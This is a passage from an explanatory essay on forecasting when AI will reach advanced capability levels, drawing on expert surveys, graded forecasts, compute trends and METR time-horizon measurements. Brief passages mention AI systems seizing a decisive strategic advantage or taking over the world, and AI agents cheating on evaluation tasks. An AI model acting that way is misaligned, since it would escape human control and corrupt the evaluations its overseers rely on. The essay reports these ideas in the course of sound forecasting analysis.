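# How fast AI capabilities will advance: forecasting timelines as a question of AI strategy

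## The question as it stood in 2017, and why strategy depends on it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability. It is best expressed as a probability for each future year, since nobody can name the year with confidence. Governments, companies and charities use timelines to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Forecasters draw on surveys of experts, measurements of past growth in computing power and capability, and models that extrapolate from those measurements.

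In June 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* by Miles Brundage, then a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the guide's advice depends on AI timelines, although it has no heading on them. It gave three reasons to start early: solutions could take a long time to put in place; some questions are easier to settle while AI is weak and few parties have a stake in the answer; and nobody knew when particular capabilities would arrive, or could rule out a surprisingly sudden advance.

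Brundage's list of open policy questions begins with what AI might become able to do, such as reading physics papers and proposing new experiments, or doing the same in other fields, "including AI development". The list mentions AI development only briefly, but it matters more than the other examples because an AI that does AI research would change the pace of all later advances.

The guide's one request for dated probabilities comes in an appendix, from Nick Beckstead, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He listed three questions that he said most needed answers. One was what set of milestones on the way to transformative AI would be best, and how likely each milestone was to be reached within 5, 10 and 15 years. Counted from 2017, the 5-year period ended in 2022 and the 10-year period ends in 2027.

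Brundage wrote that experts differed so much that readers should watch the trends for themselves and study the range of plausible scenarios more than any specific forecast. In *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists*, Wiblin (2017) asked him whether he was trying to predict what would happen and when. Brundage said not necessarily, since confident prediction was very difficult, and someone preparing for automated hacking or armed drones needs to know what is technically possible more than when an attack will come.

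Even so, some of the guide's advice is good only if its own forecast is right. Brundage expected that it would "likely be years" before putting long-term AI policy into practice became especially critical, and suggested that people without credentials might spend the next few years learning.

### Brundage's record as a forecaster

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, criticized forecasters' repeated focus on the "time until human-level AI", because machines already far exceeded people at some tasks and lagged at others. Military and robotics roadmaps set milestones for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, but based them mostly on intuition. Brundage wanted to replace intuition with explicit models that treated computer hardware, algorithms, data and human research effort as separate inputs. He cited evidence that quantitative forecasts tend to be more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range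 forecasts more accurate than long-range ones.

How much each input contributes to AI progress is still a matter of opinion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked researchers how much less progress there would have been over the past decade if a given input had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. The differences were modest, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misread the question.

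Brundage also made his own forecasts and graded them. In January 2017 he published a list for the coming year, with a confidence level for each forecast. Several were about Atari video games, then a standard test of learning systems, scored so that 0% is random play and 100% is the level of a professional games tester. He graphed the past trend, extended it by eye, and was 80% confident that the best median score across the games would be between 300% and 500% at the end of the year.

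A year later, Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, counted seven hits and four misses. He reported a Brier score of 0.22, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The published sum includes a twelfth item that the review elsewhere excludes, and without it the score is 0.21. The forecasts based on trend lines did well. The misses came from deferring to a few optimistic specialists or from taking excitement around a subfield as a sign of imminent results. Every miss overestimated progress, though some of the forecasts had no upper limit and so could not have missed by underestimating it.

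On Atari games, a system called Ape-X reached a median score of 434%, within the forecast range, but it used far more computation than its predecessors. The best system with a comparable computing budget, Rainbow, reached 223%. The forecast was therefore right about the score but would have been wrong about progress with a fixed amount of computation. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, a 2018 paper co-written by Brundage, made the general point that a performance figure means little unless we also know how much data, labour and computing went into it.

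Computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a model takes a certain total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second does about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day, and ten thousand such chips running for a hundred days do about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

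Brundage later spent six years at OpenAI and left expecting fast progress. In December 2024, two months after leaving, he made a bet with Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent sceptic of generative AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In an early snapshot, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%. The bet still has a year to run. Brundage added that he was not sure such fast progress was ideal, and that there should be "brakes".

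### What the dates refer to

Forecasters attach their dates to different events.

| Target | What has to be true | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Ability and cost, task by task |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | Ability and cost, job by job |
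| Transformative AI | AI has an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution | Effect on society |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No agreed definition | Depends on the forecaster |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Usefulness in one trade |

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about HLMI and full automation of labour in a 2016 survey, published in 2017. The Automated Coder comes from more recent models of AI progress. It needs no robots, so it could arrive long before HLMI, which covers physical work too. Transformative AI could arrive after AI reaches these levels of ability, if firms and laws adapt slowly, or before, if machines that still fail at many tasks are enough to transform the economy. A date for one target is therefore not evidence against a different date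 for another.

The term "AGI" causes the most trouble because its definition varies. Wiblin in 2017 meant a system that could do most or all of the tasks humans can do. Marcus and Brundage left robotics out of their bet. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning systems whose intellectual ability matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The company told the White House in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

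The target can shift even within one person's forecasts. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* compares two statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In 2023 Amodei thought that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour-long conversation. Later he spoke of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. The second target is far more demanding, but if both are labelled "AGI", the forecast seems only to have slipped by a year or so.

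A forecast's median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the target capability has a 50% chance of arriving, and its lower and upper quartiles are the years by which that chance reaches 25% and 75%. For example, in early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so 2028 was roughly his lower quartile. His median was 2030, and his upper quartile works out at about 2036. The range from a 10% to a 90% chance ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A headline could defensibly give his forecast as 2028 or 2030, but either year alone would leave out most of the forecast.

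### Planning without a date

The White House's 2016 report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* claimed that society should do the same things today whatever its time horizon. In the guide's reading list, Brundage singled out this claim as worth critical evaluation. He later partly agreed with it, writing in the 2018 review that most responses to rapid progress, such as more safety research or better social safety nets, are worthwhile at any speed, though with exceptions.

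The exceptions arise when two good measures compete for the same people or money and take different lengths of time to produce results. A doctorate, a new research field or a treaty takes years, while an emergency plan or a briefing for a minister takes months. The choice between them depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive.

The philosopher Toby Ord has worked through that choice in the most detail. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, he argued that when experts persistently disagree, people should spread their own probabilities widely. The experts are well informed, and most of them already have wide distributions. Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years. By transformative AI, he means roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

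Ord gives the example of a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. On Kokotajlo's distribution, with its median in 2030, it would keep less than half, though this treats the two forecasts as having the same target, which makes them look more comparable than they are. A writer should choose the book on either forecast if the next-best project is worth a third of the book's full value, but only on Ord's if it is worth two-thirds. Ord guessed that when the best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it would remain the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

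The timing of transformative AI also affects whom to persuade. If it comes in 2028, the people in charge will mostly be those in charge now. By 2035, Ord pointed out, there will be a different American president and perhaps different leading companies, and China may be ahead in chips. Plans that rely on today's officeholders therefore become less useful the later it arrives. People who stake their reputation on an early date also lose credibility if that date passes without transformative AI.

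Ord recommended hedging by putting somewhat more effort into the possibility that advanced AI arrives early than its probability alone warrants, because the world would be least prepared then. He thought governments and universities do too little of this, while specialists in AI risk may do too much and neglect slow, compounding work. He criticized officials who treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date suits them, or to wait until matters are clearer, when only crude responses will be left.

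Expert disagreement is a weaker argument for broad timelines than it looks, because part of the spread comes from people answering different questions. But the recent history of opinion supports Ord. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, describes how short timelines were popular around the end of 2024, scepticism prevailed during 2025, and many experts suddenly thought in early 2026 that an explosive acceleration was imminent. An organisation that rebuilt its plans to match each view would have done so three times in about a year and a half. Ord's own view changed little. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, lists among his views that transformative AI is likely a decade away.

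### Arrival and speed

Two forecasters can agree on when AI will reach a given level but disagree completely on how fast it will improve before and after that point. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains how the two questions are linked. Suppose an AI coding tool does 1% of the work of building the next AI. Development then goes slightly faster, and the next tool may do 5% of the work, or 50%. An AI that can do anything people do could do all of it, in millions of copies. Forecasters call the resulting acceleration a takeoff, and argue over whether it would last months or decades. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, warned policymakers to expect plateaus along the way as well.

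The arrival date determines how much time there is for slow preparations, but the time to react between the first clear warning and far more capable systems depends on how fast AI advances. A slow climb to AGI in 2032 could leave more room for correction than a sudden jump in 2040. When Beckstead was asked in 2017 for the biggest breakthrough in AI policy so far, he pointed to the idea that a fast takeoff might give someone, or some AI system, a decisive strategic advantage.

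By late 2026 the argument over speed had become practical. In November METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the plausible range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the means of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories think it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress, and they want the option of buying time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September and called for slower growth in capabilities now, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

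Deciding how much time a slowdown should buy also requires a forecast. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so on Lifland's estimate a domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the safety work was done, and an international agreement is probably necessary. An agreement might not be necessary if a year or two were enough.

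## What surveys of experts and forecasters show

The simplest way to forecast AI timelines is to ask many experts and pool their answers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported the first survey in the best-known series in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied between May and June 2016.

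People with strong views on a subject may be more willing to answer a survey about it, so Grace and colleagues left the subject out of the invitation and offered a payment. They also looked up 399 researchers who had not replied and found that they had more citations and longer careers, on average, than those who had. This difference probably did not distort the forecasts much, because among those who replied, neither citations nor seniority predicted when someone expected HLMI.

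### How three answers become a curve

Each respondent gave three points on a timeline, in one of two formats. In the fixed-year format, they gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 25 and 50 years. In the fixed-probability format, they gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The formats are logically equivalent, so someone who expects the chance to reach 50% in 25 years should also answer "50%" when asked for the chance within 25 years. But respondents who named years gave medians about 29% shorter than those who named probabilities, after allowing for region, seniority and other traits. Earlier research on forecasting had found similar effects without establishing which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

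To get a probability for every year, they fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The curve F(t) is the chance of arrival within t years, and two adjustable numbers set its shape and scale. For each person, Grace and colleagues chose the pair that minimised the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the answers. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents at each year:

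F<sub>average</sub>(t) = [F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)] / n

Both steps affect the result. A gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so it cannot represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. Averaging mixes each person's uncertainty with the disagreement between people. If one respondent in ten is sure that HLMI will arrive within nine years and the rest rule that out, the average probability is 10%, even though no respondent gave that figure.

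### Two questions, 77 years apart

The average curve reached a 10% chance of HLMI after 9 years and a 50% chance after 45 years, in 2061. Grace and colleagues asked a smaller group of respondents about full automation of labour, and that group's curve reached 10% after 20 years and 50% after 122 years.

Forecasting a later date for full automation than for HLMI is inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Slow adoption by employers does not explain the gap, since both definitions concern what machines could do. Perhaps people who read "every task" think about AI in general, while people who read "every occupation" think about the job they find hardest to imagine a machine doing.

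The answers about single jobs are even stranger. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but thought automating an AI researcher's work would take 109, even though that work is itself a collection of tasks.

Forecasts differed widely by region for distant targets but hardly at all for near ones. North Americans expected HLMI in 74 years and Asians in 30, yet both groups expected AI to drive trucks in a little over ten years, with forecasts less than six months apart. The date from any such survey therefore depends partly on where its respondents come from. Averages varied less across professions. When Toby Walsh put an almost identical question to other specialists in 2017, the medians were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. That agreement is evidence that similar wording produces similar averages, but it is little evidence that the averages are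 right.

### The series from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, repeated the survey with almost identical questions.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2022, AI Impacts found an aggregate forecast of 36.6 years to HLMI, so the predicted date had moved by about a year since 2016. Attitudes had changed much more. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 69%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

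Forecasts changed a good deal even though the overall date stayed steady. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019, in which respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every or almost every human task by 2060. Some of the 2016 respondents answered again, and their joint 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Over the same three years, forecasts for several near-term milestones moved earlier.

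AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered that October, put the HLMI date 13 years earlier than the previous year's survey had. The obvious explanation is that OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys, though AI Impacts had also widened the pool from two publication venues to six. The date for full automation came forward by 48 years, after moving 26 years later between 2016 and 2022. Swings of that size suggest that many respondents have no settled view of the question.

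Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the data and showed that fitting and pooling the curves involves many judgements. When he combined the answers about tasks (the HLMI question) with those about occupations, the chance of arrival was 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The HLMI question alone gave a 50% chance by 2047, more than twice what the combined answers imply for the late 2040s. No logical argument favours one wording over the other, so the wider, combined range is the fairer summary of what researchers believed.

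AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that includes the words "sooner than we thought". The 21-month delay is a weakness, since the respondents had seen none of the AI systems released in 2025 and 2026.

### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey took part. Critics suspect that those most worried about AI are the most likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer because he thought the questions presupposed an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

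AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers much of this criticism. About 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers cannot make up much of the sample. The clearest bias probably makes the survey's date somewhat later than a fully representative sample would give, because people who studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier but were only 84% as likely as average to take part. Grace is still right to advise readers to treat the forecasts as "rough estimates", because the choice of wording moves the date by decades, more than the known response biases do.

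Selection bias is harder to correct for among company leaders. They see systems before release, which gives them useful information. But they also chose to build AI companies, probably in part because they expected rapid progress, and they raise money on that expectation. Polling more of them would not remove the bias, since nearly all of them were selected in the same way.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

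The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid some of these problems by questioning a standing panel every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also questions members of the public, as well as superforecasters, who have proven accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of questions, from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert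 gave a 25% chance that it will arrive by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, but their median arrival year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. To get the plain chance of AGI by a given year, we have to multiply by 0.8:

- By 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20
- By 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40
- By 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60

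The median expert's forecast is therefore about a 20% chance by 2039, rising to 50% around 2057 if the chance increases evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians and may come from different people. Even so, "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates their forecasts.

The institute asked panellists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, so they had to forecast each other's judgments as well as the technology. A system could meet the definition for a year or two before most panellists accepted that it did, and a model that a company keeps for its own use would not count at all. Both factors make the forecast dates later than the date the capability is first reached.

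An earlier question from the panel led to a similar dispute. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. A reader objected that the post had probably misreported what the panellists were asked. The 23% figure does seem high next to a 20% chance of AGI nine years later, although the first is an average and the second comes from medians.

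The panel's AGI is in some ways an easier target than HLMI, since it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. Yet the panel's 50% date is about ten years later than the one AI Impacts found for HLMI in 2023. The panellists are different people, and they answered after more than two further years of rapid progress. The later date is more evidence that forecasts depend heavily on the question and the group. The panellists also disagree widely among themselves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty.

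### How the forecasts have scored

Enough time has passed to test some of these forecasts. In 2016 Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, who expected AI to reach 20 of 32 milestones within ten years. They expected AI to translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, which was about right. They expected it to write a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade by 2026, but chatbots could do this by 2023. Their forecast date for truck driving, 2027, has not yet arrived. They were too optimistic about robots, expecting one to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, when none could.

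Their largest error in the other direction was about mathematics. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the undergraduate Putnam competition in about 2050, and to routinely produce theorems fit for top journals without help in about 2059.

More recent forecasters also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. While the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. That score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*.

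In October 2026, Benjamin Todd graded a wider set of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He had argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* that there was a significant chance of AGI by that year, and critics had accused him of believing company hype.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
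| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a coding test, at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize rank (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

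Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on both tests, so the typical panellist missed by more. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. He gives two reasons for his own errors. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow partway back to the older trend. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as a small step, although on a logarithmic scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

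The sample is small, and a model that reasons better will do better on both tests, so the two errors are weaker evidence than two independent errors would be. But a different group of people answered AI Digest's survey, and they erred in the same direction. Brundage's errors in 2017 had all been overestimates, so forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress.

Company leaders were among the few whose forecasts were too fast, though not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to eighteen. Applying that one-to-three factor to Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 gives a range from late 2026 to about early 2031. This extends the rule far beyond its evidence, since Todd checked only 18 months of forecasts. Todd's own median forecast for frontier AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may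 have been too high.

### The mathematics forecasts

The seven Millennium Prize problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and each carries a $1 million prize. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of that rank in about 2054. OpenAI solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). Todd writes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

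The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did better, partly because its question also counted substantial assistance from AI. Its median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One event cannot prove a 10% forecast wrong, but a date of 2054 is hard to defend on those grounds. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027 and calls that "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict such progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

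### Whether the errors carry over to AGI

A forecaster who was wrong about mathematics could still be right about AGI. A computer can often check whether a proof or test answer is correct, which makes such tasks unusually easy to train AI for. Much office work can't be checked this way. The definitions of HLMI and AGI also contain the word "every", so the date depends on the last task or occupation that AI masters. AI could solve a Millennium problem 28 years earlier than forecast without bringing that date forward. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, which is the closest thing so far to a test of their views on the wider economy.

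This defence is reasonable but incomplete. Before 2026, Todd had relied on a similar argument about mathematics. He thought AI might do well on hard problems with known answers but still lack the insight to solve open ones. AI closed that gap within about a year. The long-range dates depend on the same judgments about which tasks are hard that proved wrong in mathematics, and forecasters have no record of success at that range to weigh against the failure. If AI takes over much of AI research, the occupations slowest to be automated may also be automated sooner than forecasters assume.

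The panel's forecasts have changed only a little so far. In 2025 and again in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated recent progress the most, raised their average about twice as much as the experts did.

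## What the measured trends show

Forecasters can use measurements of past progress to check experts' judgment. They can also use them to estimate dates for milestones like those Beckstead asked for in 2017, because a steady trend reaches each level at a predictable time. Some trends track what developers put into AI, chiefly computing power and better algorithms, while others track what AI can do.

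### Computing power and algorithms

In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) examined 123 systems and found that training computation had doubled about every six months since around 2010. Over five years, computation would grow about 200,000-fold at OpenAI's rate and about 1,000-fold at Sevilla's. Later work at the research institute Epoch AI estimated growth of four to five times a year, close to the slower rate.

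Algorithms improve too, so developers need less computation each year to get the same result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, which means it fell about 2.8-fold (2<sup>12/8</sup>) per year.

Effective compute combines the two trends. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, defines it as training compute times "compute multipliers", Anthropic's term for improvements in algorithms. If training compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, effective compute grows about 12.6-fold, doubling every 3.3 months. This estimate is uncertain because Ho's 95% interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, so yearly growth could be anywhere from about 8-fold to 24-fold.

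The supply of chips is now growing more slowly than training compute did. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated from data up to mid-2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. A company can still expand its largest training run faster by using a bigger share of its chips, but only for a while. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, effective compute would grow 7-fold a year instead of 12.6-fold. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

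The shortage of computing power could become much worse around 2030, according to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* The total computing power available worldwide was still tripling every year in July 2026, but part of that growth came from diverting chip production away from phones, computers and games machines. The AI industry is on course to take a huge fraction of the world's chips and memory by 2030, leaving little more to divert. Factories can't expand quickly either, because the number of machines that print chips grows by only about 20% a year. Scarcity is already affecting prices. The cost of a given amount of computing used to fall by about 30% a year, but the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. If transformative AI has not arrived by about 2030, it may therefore take longer than today's trends suggest.

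### How METR measures a time horizon

Effective compute does not tell us what an AI can do with it. The best-known measure of that is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a computer can check.
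2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the other tasks it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for cheating and correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

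The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>]

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. The horizon describes a task's difficulty, and an AI often finishes such a task several times faster than a person would.

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. That ratio implies a k of about 0.86, which would make the 99% horizon about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. An AI with a 12-hour 50% horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person at most three or four minutes. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

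### From hours to a working month

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and measured a faster recent trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its two lead forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for one and 4.5 for the other.

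Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings. That would take about 27 months at seven months per doubling, until May 2028, but only about 15 months at four months per doubling, until May 2027.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's latest measurements, with longer tasks added. According to reporting by The Information, summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks AI can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from a 40-hour week to a working month in about seven months.

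Forecasters again underestimated progress. In spring 2026, when the record 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the record at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

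The median expert also gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 8-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Reaching eight hours from the May figure takes fewer than one and a half doublings, or about ten months even at the old seven-month doubling time. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is still about a fifth of its 50% horizon, it is already roughly eight hours.

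Cotra, who works at METR, did only a little better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that in January she guessed a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours, and her 80th was 40 hours, or one working week.

### How reliable the horizons are

METR's test is now too easy to measure the best models precisely. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even the task set METR (2026) introduced in January had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that decided an earlier set of scores, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies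 deliberately train their models to do.

The growth rate is more dependable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change, however, if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

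Equal steps on the graph also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it does not explain the growth since models passed the 30-minute mark.

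Longer horizons would mean less if AI needed more and more money to reach them, since the definition of HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than people. Wiblin had worried about this in January, but a Redwood Research analysis had largely changed his mind by July. On METR's tasks, successful AI work cost about 3% as much as human work, and that percentage had not risen as the tasks got longer.

### A faster trend since 2024

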